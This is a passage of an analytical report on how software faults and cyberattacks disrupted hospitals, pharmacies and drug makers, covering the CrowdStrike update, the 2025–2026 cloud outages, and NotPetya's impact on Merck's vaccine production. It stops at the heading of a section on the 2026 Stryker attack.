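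At ECU Health, more than two hours passed between the first reports and the call to the executive on duty, and the hospitals' central command post opened at 5.30 am. Technicians and clinical informaticists, staff who work on both patient care and computer systems, then went from ward to ward, putting sticky notes on crashed machines that someone had already reported. Most devices were working within a day, and the last command post closed about 30 hours after the first crashes. The crashed machines kept all their data, unlike the computers that an attacker erased at the medical supplier Stryker in 2026.

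By 29 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online worldwide was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update, according to the company's *Executive Summary* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so by this measure the recovery was complete or nearly complete. But the percentage covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still out of use after ten days could have been higher than 1 per cent.

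### What happened in hospitals

Pharmacy Times reported that hospitals in Germany, Israel and elsewhere cancelled non-urgent operations, and that emergency phone lines failed in several US states, including Alaska, New Hampshire and Ohio. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) noted on the day of the outage that the effects varied considerably between hospitals.

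A year later, researchers at the University of California San Diego published a more systematic count in the journal JAMA Network Open, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. Their system regularly contacted hospitals' internet-facing services and recorded which ones stopped responding, so they didn't have to ask the hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, the system tested open network ports and the standard connections through which hospitals exchange patient data.

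The researchers found disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals. That is an average of about one and a half services per hospital, so a hospital counted among the 759 had not necessarily come to a halt. More than a fifth of the services were directly connected with patients, while 631 services, or 58.5 per cent, were either unrelated to clinical work or impossible to classify.

The method doesn't depend on what hospitals remember or choose to admit, but it can't detect failures in systems that aren't visible from the internet. ECU Health's record system kept working while thousands of its workstations crashed, and a scan from the internet could have missed most of those crashes. The method can also overstate the damage, because a service may stop answering for an unrelated reason or because staff have switched it off as a precaution. Nor does it measure harm to patients. Medical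 records would be needed to find out whether anyone received the wrong dose or waited too long for treatment.

Dennis and colleagues, who helped run the response, write that ECU Health kept operating as usual. They have some reason to see the response favourably, although they also criticise the slow first alert. In the months before the outage, the hospitals had given clinical staff mobile phones. Many of these kept working, and nurses could use them when giving medicines if the nearby computers were down.

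Other hospitals had to rely on paper, which creates work later. After the outage, staff at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, rushed to update the electronic records, according to Healthcare Brew. Its report two years later describes better procedures for working without computers as a big part of being prepared.

### Prescriptions, pharmacies and drug makers

The clearest effects on medicines were at the end of the supply chain, where doctors prescribe them and pharmacists hand them out. A doctor told Fortune (2024) that every computer in his clinic was down when he arrived. He couldn't see what his patients were taking, use his drug monitoring program or send prescriptions to pharmacies electronically, so his team wrote everything by hand.

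The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Community pharmacies report prescription delays caused by global IT outage* (2024) described a similar problem on a national scale in Britain. The health service in England reported that trouble with EMIS, a system for appointments and patient records, disrupted most general practices. Prescriptions from the national electronic service reached pharmacies late. The health service fell back on paper records and handwritten prescriptions.

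In these cases the pharmacy could have had the medicine in stock, but it didn't have the prescription, so extra stock wouldn't have helped. Handwritten prescriptions did help, at least for patients who could get to the surgery and then to the pharmacy. A patient who had ordered a repeat prescription a week early would hardly have noticed the outage, but someone who had just taken their last tablet might have had a difficult day.

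There is little evidence of how the update affected drug makers. WhosWho.mt, a Maltese business site, cited unnamed sources who reported serious disruption to internal online systems at the local operations of Teva, which makes generic medicines there, and Baxter, a medical supplier. Some companies in the industry reported minimal disruption while others were still assessing the damage, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Pharma, healthcare among sectors disrupted by global IT outage*. Neither report shows that a plant lost a batch or that a patient went without a medicine because a factory stopped.

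Companies have little reason to publicise a lost batch, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that no batches were lost. But a large and lasting interruption would have been hard to hide, because wholesalers and hospitals would have noticed the missing deliveries. The most likely explanation is that most plants kept running or recovered within days, and that stocks covered the gap. Falcon runs on ordinary computers rather than on controllers, and the faulty file didn't affect Mac or Linux machines. A plant could therefore lose its office systems, and perhaps its operators' screens, while its controllers kept working.

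### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values the code supplies from 20 to 21. From 27 July, the tool that builds the sensor compared that number with the number of fields in each form. The company planned extra checks in the validator for 19 August. Automated tests now try every field with something other than a wildcard, and each new data file has to run in a test system before release, which the July file had not done. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and procedures.

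These measures deal well with the bug CrowdStrike knows about, but the new release procedure is more important for bugs nobody has found yet. CrowdStrike now sends data files to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups, pausing each time to check for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files.

That choice lets medicine makers protect their most sensitive equipment. A plant could let its office computers take each new file at once and make the filling line wait until the next day, though the filling line would then go without the latest protection for a day. Somebody at the plant would also have to know which computers belong in which group and keep the list up to date as equipment changes.

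### Microsoft's work on the kernel

A staged release reduces the number of computers that crash. Moving security software out of the kernel should prevent a similar error from crashing the computer at all. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver. Microsoft met the main security vendors that September to discuss what they would need, and in June 2025 it announced a private trial of a new platform for them, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2025).

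Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. As Microsoft's *What's next* explains, Windows now detects events such as a program opening a file or changing a setting, and notifies the security product, which runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. The product can then have Windows block the action. If a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, Windows' recovery mechanisms should get the computer running again.

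Under this arrangement, the July bug would still have crashed the sensor, because the sensor would have tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. But Windows would have kept running, temporarily without some of its protection, and the computer could have downloaded the corrected file. Nearly all of the manual repair would have been unnecessary.

Microsoft has added a feature called quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that can't start look for a repair over the network. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services* covered it in 2025. The feature could save technicians many visits, but a computer on an isolated factory network may not be able to use it.

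Most customers won't benefit from the new platform immediately. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to have their first products on it by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike gave the first quarter of 2027 for Falcon, and Microsoft expected only a preview of its own Defender product by then. Other vendors gave dates as late as the middle of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel, so Falcon may keep a kernel driver for some time. Microsoft hasn't forbidden such drivers, as IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out.

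Factories may have to wait longest. The platform is for Windows 11, and a computer that came with a filling line in 2016 probably runs an older version. The factory can't simply upgrade it, because the line's manufacturer may not support Windows 11 and the factory would have to show again that the equipment works properly.

Some mistakes would do the same damage even if security software ran outside the kernel. IlSoftware.it notes that a security program can still freeze, slow a computer down or apply a wrong rule. Suppose a new data file causes a security product to mistake a factory's batch-record program for malicious software. The product blocks the program on every computer, as it would a real threat. The computers stay on and a corrected file can reach them within minutes, so this is much easier to repair than the crashes of 2024. But until the corrected file arrives, nobody can open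 a batch record.

As security vendors move to Microsoft's platform, they come to share a new component, and an error in it could affect all their customers at once. In July 2024, a hospital that used another company's security product instead of CrowdStrike's had no trouble with its own computers. Windows runs on more than a billion devices, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*, so the number at risk could be much larger than the 8.5 million affected then. How much the shared platform adds to the danger is debatable, because all those computers already depend on Microsoft's kernel. For preventing accidental crashes, the move looks worthwhile, since it replaces many vendors' kernel code with one set of components that Microsoft can test together with Windows.

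Updates are becoming faster and more frequent. Microsoft used to update the part of Defender that detects intruders on company computers through the monthly Windows updates. In May 2026 it began to send these improvements separately, and companies that use its automatic update service receive them without doing anything, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026). Microsoft also advertises that customers of its Autopatch service install updates over 40 per cent faster than those who manage updates on their own servers. Faster updates give intruders less time to use a known flaw, but they also leave less time to notice a bad update before it reaches the remaining computers, unless the vendor pauses between stages or the plant delays the update on some of its machines.

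## Bugs in shared cloud services: AWS, Google and Cloudflare in 2025

The CrowdStrike update crashed customers' own computers, which their technicians could repair. When a cloud service fails, the faulty machines belong to the provider, so customers have to wait or work without it. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare each had a large outage in 2025 that involved no attacker. A Microsoft outage in November 2026 lasted longer than any of them.

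### AWS: the missing addresses

AWS runs its data centres in groups called regions. The Northern Virginia region offers DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. Software updates these addresses as machines are added or removed.

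AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how that software failed. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new set of addresses, or plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect from separate locations. They had a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, they did:

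1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
4. The second Enactor deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one now in force.

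DynamoDB's name in that region no longer pointed to any addresses. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to intervene by hand. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours 37 minutes.

The outage continued for nearly 12 more hours. AWS also rents out virtual servers, and the software that manages the physical machines under them has to renew a "lease" on each machine regularly. It needs DynamoDB for this, and many leases had run out while the database was down. When the database came back, the software had so many leases to renew that attempts expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which restored the leases by 5.28 am.

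Another backlog then delayed the network settings for new servers. A program that takes broken machines out of service treated some of these servers as faulty and repeatedly removed and restored them, until engineers switched off part of the automation.

Servers that were already running kept working, but customers could not reliably start new ones. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region had trouble using certain accounts with Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, because Redshift checked those accounts through Virginia. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the bug.

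### Google Cloud: a blank field

The Google outage of 12 June 2025 was more like CrowdStrike's. Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May, Google began adding code for a new quota check, one region at a time. The code could not handle a blank field, but no policy used that code yet, so the staged release did not expose the bug.

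Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the system. *Google Cloud Major Outage*, a reprint of Google's first analysis by its customer TrustLayer, describes this as an automated update. Google copies quota policies to all its regions within seconds, so Service Control read the blank fields and crashed in every region, then restarted and crashed again.

According to Google's full report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were at work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new check had its own off switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. But in one of the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all requested policies from the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Service Control lacked the usual safeguard against this, which is to wait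 a random and increasing time before each new attempt.

Google's status page depended on the failed service, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and received no warning of the outage.

Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that it lets requests through if a check stops working. That is reasonable for quotas, because a customer would probably just use too much computing for a while. A medicine plant could not safely let its weighing software fail open, because the wrong ingredient might get into a batch.

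### Cloudflare: a file over the limit

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks and bots (automated visitors). Its bot detector uses a file of "features", traits of a request that help distinguish a program from a person. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could see more tables. A query that generated a file for the company's traffic-handling software did not specify which database it wanted, so its results now included duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of the software crashed, because its developers had not written it to reject such a file and keep using the previous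 one. Cloudflare now intends to check the files it generates as strictly as files from users.

Cloudflare (2025) first suspected an attack. Its engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, so the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on, and the network failed, recovered and failed again. By coincidence, the company's status page, which ran on unrelated equipment, also went down. The gradual release, which usually helps to contain a fault, made this one harder to diagnose. The first errors appeared at 11.28 UTC, and a correct file was in place at 14.30.

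For customers on an older version, the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real people. Many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because Cloudflare's login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

### Microsoft 365 in November 2026

Most affected users could not reach Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, for almost 24 hours from 12 November 2026. Connections to it pass through a gateway, a large group of servers that also handles traffic for other Microsoft 365 services. Starting in July, Microsoft had installed a fix on these servers in stages over several weeks. The fix contained a bug, but the servers ran without trouble for more than three months.

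Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, as explaining that the bug made servers stop responding under certain loads. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker ones. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the gateway as part of normal operations. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and US traffic was at its daily peak.

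When servers stopped responding, software redirected their users to the others. That works well if only a few fail. If the total load stays the same and 14 per cent of servers are out, each remaining server carries

1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16

times its usual share. With 80 per cent out, it would carry five times its usual share. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft had divided the gateway into parts to contain such failures, but a separate fault let this one spread worldwide.

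Microsoft took about three hours to establish that the main problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic, judging by the times in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Its usual tools could not quickly undo a change from July, so engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a correction, restart it again and return it to the group. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed many of the servers that came back.

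Microsoft found no business messages that were permanently lost. During the outage, it extended the time Exchange would keep trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours. An order emailed to a medicine wholesaler would therefore still have arrived, though late.

### How the faults spread

| | Hidden bug | What set it off | Spread | Fault corrected | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
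| Google, June 2025 | No handling of blank fields | New quota policy | All regions in seconds | 40 minutes | Up to 2 h 40 min for Service Control |
| AWS, October 2025 | Age of plan checked only once | A delayed update | One region at once, then other services | 2 h 37 min | 14½ hours for most services |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Crash above 200 features | Change of database permissions | Its whole network in minutes | 3 hours | 5 h 40 min |
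| Microsoft, November 2026 | Faulty fix from July | More traffic, fewer servers | Most of the gateway in under 2 hours | In groups, from about 15 hours | Almost 24 hours |

At Google and Cloudflare, automation copied bad data to every region or machine before anyone could inspect it. Google's engineers could hardly have reacted faster, but they were too late to stop the bad policy from reaching every region. A pause between regions would have helped far more, and Google has promised to introduce one. Microsoft released its July fix slowly, but software that automatically moved users away from failed servers caused the damage.

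The Google and Cloudflare outages began as common-mode failures, because identical programs read the same bad data. The AWS outage was mainly a cascade from one missing set of addresses. Microsoft's outage was both a common-mode failure and a cascade, because every server had the same bug and the overload passed from server to server.

Microsoft also had a second gateway of a different design, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Teams could use it, so chats and meetings kept working for most of the outage, while Exchange could not and stayed down. This is good evidence that varied software helps keep services running, although switching Teams traffic between the two gateways had helped to cause the overload.

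In all four cases, the return of service caused a surge of work. At Cloudflare, the surge came from a backlog of people trying to log in. A wholesaler that restarts its ordering system after a day's outage may face a similar surge if pharmacies send two days' orders at once.

### Hospitals, pharmacies and drug makers

The AWS, Google and Cloudflare reports describe failed requests and how the companies restored their own services. They do not mention hospitals, pharmacies or drug makers, so they do not show whether the failures delayed any medicine.

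During the Microsoft outage, the health service in England turned to other computer systems or paper records, according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. A health workers' union said that emergency call handlers could not pass on patients' details in the usual way, although life-threatening cases appeared to be unaffected. The National Pharmacy Association told the news agency AFP that its members had trouble communicating with doctors' offices, which delayed prescriptions. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reported that hospitals in Canada lost email and, in some cases, Teams.

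These accounts describe delays. The British ones appeared during the outage or as it was ending, which was too early to establish whether patients were harmed. The evidence on drug makers is even weaker. Media Drum World's *Microsoft outage hits UK hospitals, GPs, schools, police* (2026), a summary compiled with AI tools, says the outage hit pharmaceutical firms in Asia, but it does not name them or say what stopped.

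Losing email mainly slows the messages that tell a pharmacy what to hand out, but a failure of a wholesaler's computers can stop medicines from reaching pharmacies. The CrowdStrike update disrupted a third of deliveries to pharmacies in England because it affected one major wholesaler, according to The Independent's *Third of England’s pharmacy drug supplies hit by global IT outage*.

### What a factory loses and what keeps running

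Controllers that store their programs and setpoints locally keep working during a cloud outage. But the plant may lose planning software, batch records, email or remote support from an equipment supplier, depending on which of these it has moved to the cloud.

How a plant sets up its systems matters as much as which provider it chooses. During the AWS outage, a batch-record system on a server that was already running could have kept working if it did not need DynamoDB or another failed service. A system that starts extra servers for the morning shift might have failed. Cloudflare's Access product controls who can open a company's applications. When it broke, people who were already logged in could continue, but most new logins failed. At a plant that used Access, the operators on duty could have finished their work while the next shift was locked out.

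Alarms that rely on cloud services need particular care. Suppose a cold store sends its temperature readings to a cloud service, which phones an engineer if they rise. If the service fails, the refrigerators keep running, but no engineer gets a call if they later break down. Staff may take the silence to mean that all is well, and some Google customers could have made that mistake in June 2025. A telephone fallback can also fail. During the October outage, callers to companies that used Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre service, heard busy tones or error messages.

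A cloud outage is most dangerous for a batch at a time-critical step. If a controller cannot end a fermentation without an instruction from a cloud-based execution system, it may keep the fermentation running at the correct temperature for hours after the cells should have been harvested.

Plants should expect more than one such outage. One tracker counted 18 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). It had recorded 44 in the previous six years, though part of the rise could come from better record-keeping. Most outages affect only some regions or services, so any one plant would notice far fewer.

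Local controllers can share a bug too. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre that serves the London region. The site had two supply lines, A and B, and workers had disconnected B at a circuit breaker for repairs. When A failed, the controllers should have started the diesel generators. But their sensors measured the voltage on the supplier's side of the breaker, where B was still live, so the controllers detected power and never started the generators. The backup controller used the same program and sensors, so it could not prevent the failure.

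The batteries ran out within minutes. Staff had tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controllers blocked the command because of the same voltage reading (Google Cloud, 2026). Power began to return after about an hour. Most customers' services took about six hours to return, partly because engineers had to check storage devices that had lost power without shutting down properly.

A medicine cold store with two supply lines and a generator could have the same flaw. Even if the generator starts correctly when both lines are cut at the source, that test doesn't show how it behaves when one line is live but disconnected. Google has since corrected the controllers' logic and written instructions for starting the generators by hand before the batteries run out. Staff at the site now practise the procedure twice per shift.

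## NotPetya and vaccine production at Merck in 2017

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through the computers of Merck, the American drug maker known as MSD outside the United States and Canada. The company temporarily shut down production, and a month later it was still not producing any active ingredient in bulk. The effects lasted for months, whereas the CrowdStrike update and the cloud outages disrupted companies for hours or days, with little sign of lost medicine production. Merck had to report the effects to its shareholders, so there is an unusually good record of what it lost and how it made up the shortfall.

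### From an accounting program to 40,000 machines

Companies that do business in Ukraine use a program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. Before 14 April 2017, intruders got into its developer's systems, including those that distribute updates. They hid a backdoor in the updates, giving them a secret way in. A Merck server in Ukraine checked for new versions automatically and received the altered program. The backdoor's messages to the intruders looked like routine checks for updates, and antivirus tools didn't detect them. This account comes from Merck's investigation, quoted in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling on Merck's insurance by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey.

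Releasing updates in stages could have limited the CrowdStrike crashes, but it probably would not have stopped the M.E.Doc intruders. They had access to the vendor's systems for more than ten weeks before NotPetya struck, and a staged release does not catch an update that does no visible harm.

Once NotPetya was running on one computer, it copied itself to others on the same network. One of its methods was EternalBlue, a leaked US National Security Agency tool that exploits a bug in Windows file sharing, according to Dark Reading's *Ransomware Attack on Merck Caused Widespread Disruption to Operations* (2017). Microsoft had released a patch for that bug in March. But NotPetya also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so it could take over patched computers too.

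NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes. The total eventually passed 40,000, at a company with about 69,000 employees. Even if Merck's staff had cut every connection after five minutes, they would have saved only about half of those machines. A company has to divide its network before an attack to contain malware that spreads this fast.

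On each machine, NotPetya encrypted data, including the index that Windows uses to find files on the disk, and left the computer unable to start. It then displayed a demand for payment, like ransomware, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. Researchers later concluded that NotPetya was a wiper, a program built to destroy data, because the files couldn't be recovered even after payment, according to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Attack Had Significant Impact on Merck Revenue*. Repairs were much harder than after the CrowdStrike update, which left data intact. A wiped computer needs its software reinstalled, and its data is gone unless the owner has a backup that the malware didn't reach.

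Merck was probably not the intended target. Most of the damage was in Ukraine, and in February 2018 the British and American governments blamed Russia (Fortune, 2018). Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too. The security company Kaspersky and other analysts estimated that NotPetya had hit at least 2,000 organisations, including the parcel carrier FedEx and the shipping company Maersk, which had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers. Malware that hits both a medicine maker and its carriers can disrupt delivery as well as production. Merck reported that it kept shipping products throughout, so its deliveries don't seem to have been disrupted on a large scale.

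### The order in which production returned

Merck (2017) described the state of its plants on 28 July, 31 days after the attack.

| Stage | Work done there | State after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | Making the substance that gives a medicine its effect | Restoration under way, no bulk product yet |
| Formulation | Turning that substance into tablets, injections or other usable forms | Partly restored |
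| Packaging | Putting the finished medicine into labelled packs | Largely restored |
| External manufacturing | Production by other companies for Merck | Unaffected |

Merck didn't explain this order, but packaging is the last stage, so restoring it first lets a company sell medicine it has already made, whereas a restarted fermentation tank produces nothing to sell for weeks. Active ingredients for vaccines and other biologics are also among the hardest things to make without working software.

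A gap at the first stage of production reaches customers late. If a plant makes no active ingredient in July, it may have too few vials in the autumn or the following year. Merck's figures fit this pattern. The company lost about $135 million of sales in the third quarter and $125 million in the fourth. Its *2017 Form 10-K* (2018), the annual report to the US financial regulator, forecast roughly another $200 million of lost sales in 2018 because of a backlog of orders, though all the company's plants were running again by then. More than 40 per cent of the expected loss therefore fell in the year after the attack.

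Accounts differ on how much production stopped and for how long. Mezher (2017), in *Merck*, a news report for regulatory specialists, describes a temporary halt at one facility. But Merck's own statements describe disruption to manufacturing worldwide, and its description of its plants in late July is hard to reconcile with a halt at a single site. Two years later, Fierce Pharma's *Merck siphons off Gardasil CDC supplies again as global sales surge* reported that the attack had crippled production for several months.

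It is also unclear which computer failures kept the plants idle. Merck argued in court that the malware had taken production facilities and critical applications offline, but the court didn't say in its ruling whether any controllers failed. A plant may have to stop even if it loses only its Windows computers, the kind NotPetya attacked. Eldon Sprickerhoff, the founder of the security firm eSentire, told Dark Reading that manufacturers should keep office and industrial networks strictly apart, but in practice "there are always access overlaps".

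Merck was confident that it could keep supplying Keytruda, a cancer medicine; Januvia, for type 2 diabetes; and Zepatier, for hepatitis C. Its sales figures partly support this. Between the second and third quarters, sales of Keytruda rose from $881 million to $1,047 million, and sales of Januvia and a related product rose slightly. Sales of Zepatier fell from $517 million to $468 million, though Merck also expected competition and declining patient numbers to reduce them. Sales to wholesalers don't precisely measure what patients receive, but a serious interruption would probably have reduced them.

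Merck reported delays for "certain other products in certain markets" but did not name them. In September 2017, two members of Congress, worried about the supply of life-saving drugs, asked the company for a briefing. A spokesperson replied that Merck had given priority to life-saving or medically significant medicines and vaccines (Mezher, 2017, *Congress Sets Sights on Pharma Cybersecurity After Attack*). That policy is sensible, but it is difficult to judge how well Merck carried it out without a list of the delayed products.

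### Lost sales, costs and a loan

Reports of the attack often cite three sums from Merck's third quarter together, but they measure different things. Merck lost $135 million in revenue from orders it couldn't fill. It also had $175 million in costs, spread across production and operating expenses, as its finance chief explained in the *MRK Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017). The third sum, $240 million, came from a loan of vaccine.

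Merck had borrowed doses of Gardasil 9 from a stockpile of children's vaccines owned by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Gardasil 9 protects against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. In its third-quarter results, Merck (2017) reported that the loan had reduced sales by about $240 million. Although the doses went to customers, Merck owed the government the same number and postponed the corresponding revenue until it returned them, as *Merck Swings to Loss as Cyberattack Hurts Sales* (Hufford and Loftus, 2017) explained.

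Merck returned some of the doses before the end of the year, which reduced the loan's effect on 2017 sales to $125 million, according to its full-year results. A year later, Merck reported that replacing the rest had added about $125 million to 2018 sales. Over the two years, the loan cost the company almost no revenue.

| Amount | Period | What it measures | Loss or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $135 million | Third quarter of 2017 | Orders Merck couldn't fill | Loss |
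| $125 million | Fourth quarter of 2017 | Orders Merck couldn't fill | Loss |
| About $200 million | 2018, as forecast that February | Sales affected by the backlog | Expected loss |
| $285 million | All of 2017 | Production and repair costs, after $45 million from insurers | Loss |
| $240 million | Third quarter of 2017 | Borrowed Gardasil 9 | Timing |

The loan also makes Gardasil's sales a misleading measure of how many people received the vaccine. Reported sales fell by 22 per cent from a year earlier, from $860 million to $675 million. With the $240 million added back, they would have been $915 million, a rise of about 6 per cent, so shipments probably grew.

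The losses in Merck's accounts, including the forecast for 2018 and the costs that insurers had already covered, come to

260 + 200 + 285 + 45 = $790 million.

Merck's insurance claim was much larger, at $1.4 billion. According to SC Media, it covered production losses, outside security firms and replacement computers. Part of the difference may come from later costs, or from items that an insurance policy counts differently from company accounts. A company also has good reason to claim everything its policy might cover, so $1.4 billion is better read as an upper estimate. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded warlike acts. Paganini's *Merck settles with insurers regarding a $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya damages* reports that the courts rejected that argument and the two sides settled in January 2024.

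Even so, the size of the claim indicates that most of the loss came from production and other work that stopped while the computers were down. The claim works out at about $35,000 for each of the 40,000 infected machines. At an average of $3,000 each, which is generous for an office computer, replacing them all would have cost $120 million, less than a tenth of the total.

The attack was a manageable setback for Merck financially. The company lost $260 million of sales in 2017, about 0.6 per cent of the year's total of $40.1 billion, and told investors that the overall effect of cyberattacks had not been material. But running out of a cheap vaccine with no substitute could be a serious problem for a country, even if it hardly affected the manufacturer's revenue.

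### The stockpile as a buffer

The CDC created its first stockpiles of children's vaccines in 1983 to help control outbreaks and cover brief production problems. Older doses go onto the market before they expire and new ones replace them, so the reserve consists of ordinary, usable vaccine that can go straight to clinics in an emergency. In an undated account of the programme, the CDC said it aimed to hold a six-month national supply of every recommended childhood vaccine, but it had no stockpile for some of them.

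At an assumed $150 to $200 a dose, the $240 million loan in 2017 would amount to 1.2 to 1.6 million doses. The reserve was especially important for Gardasil 9 because it had been the only HPV vaccine on sale in the United States since late 2016.

Merck gave two reasons for the loan: the production shutdown and higher demand than it had planned for. It didn't say how much each contributed, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole $240 million to NotPetya. In 2019 demand alone led Merck to borrow from the stockpile again, because sales were growing quickly in China, elsewhere in Asia and in Europe. It took half of the CDC's stock, according to the headline of BioPharma-Reporter's *Merck forced to borrow half of CDC stockpiles of Gardasil* (2019).

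The second loan helped Merck meet demand but left the country with less protection. If NotPetya had struck in late 2019, Merck would have had about half as much vaccine to borrow, when it was already struggling to make enough. A reserve that companies use to cover ordinary growth in demand may be low when an emergency comes.

### Did patients go without?

Merck's reports, the court ruling and the press coverage mention no patient who missed a dose of Gardasil 9 because of the attack. The court also noted no evidence of injury or death from NotPetya. This is only modest reassurance, because the lawsuit was about property damage, and neither side had much reason to search vaccination records for missed appointments.

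A short delay would in any case have done little harm to most people who were due an HPV vaccine. The CDC recommends it routinely for adolescents, and it prevents cancers that usually develop many years after infection. A teenager who gets a dose in October instead of August is slightly less protected for those two months. Someone who needs insulin can't wait that long, so the Gardasil case is a poor guide to what would happen if insulin production stopped.

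The evidence on hepatitis B vaccine is less clear. *NotPetya Ransomware Disrupts Merck Vaccine Production* (MDL, 2017), an August 2017 post on a University of Hawaii website, quoted a CDC notice that Merck was not distributing its adult vaccine and didn't expect to until the end of 2018. Merck expected its children's vaccine to be unavailable from early August 2017 until early 2018. This could have been more serious than a shortage of Gardasil, because the CDC recommends hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns.

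MDL attributes the gap to NotPetya, but the quoted notice gives no cause. The dates suggest a link for the children's vaccine, which ran out about six weeks after the attack. For the adult vaccine, a gap of nearly a year and a half is long compared with the time Merck's plants took to recover, so there may have been another problem as well.

Whatever the cause of the shortage, the CDC expected Merck's rival GlaxoSmithKline to have enough hepatitis B vaccine for both adults and children, although clinics might not always get the vials or syringes they preferred. Merck's version for dialysis patients remained available. This forecast doesn't prove that every clinic received what it needed, but it suggests that the country could lose one of its main producers for months without running out of vaccine.

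### Why the damage stayed limited

Merck had several advantages that another company might lack. Its external manufacturers kept working, probably because their computers were on separate networks. It had enough finished and half-finished medicine to keep shipping while its plants were down. There was a public reserve of Gardasil 9, and a competitor had a spare supply of hepatitis B vaccine.

GlaxoSmithKline could help because its own production was working, which was partly luck. M.E.Doc was a standard program for companies in Ukraine, and NotPetya could enter any of them in the same way. If both producers of a vaccine had lost their plants for a month, neither could have covered for the other. The CDC's stockpile would have helped only with vaccines it held, and it contained no cancer or diabetes medicines.

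The attackers also appear to have had no interest in medicine supply. They released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it reached Merck through a tax program in one national office. Someone who wanted to cause a shortage could pick a medicine with a single producer and little stock, or attack again as the plants restarted. Merck was not attacked again while it rebuilt, so it had time to recover and could choose which products to restore first.

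The Merck case is persuasive evidence that a single infected server can stop much of a global drug maker's production, but much weaker evidence that such a stoppage would leave patients without medicine. That would happen on a large scale only if stocks, rival producers and public reserves failed or ran out before the plants recovered, and the known vaccine shortages in 2017 were not that severe.

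## Stryker and West: two medical suppliers attacked in 2026

On 11 March 2026, intruders attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, and reportedly erased tens of thousands of its computers and phones with a command that the company's own administrators use. This method was quicker than that of NotPetya, which reached Merck through a tax program and copied itself from machine to machine. Two months later, West Pharmaceutical Services, which makes stoppers and seals for injectable medicines, found intruders in its network and took its systems offline worldwide. Both companies had to stop production. West's shutdown was potentially more serious for medicine supply because rival drug makers buy their stoppers from West.

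### A command meant for lost laptops

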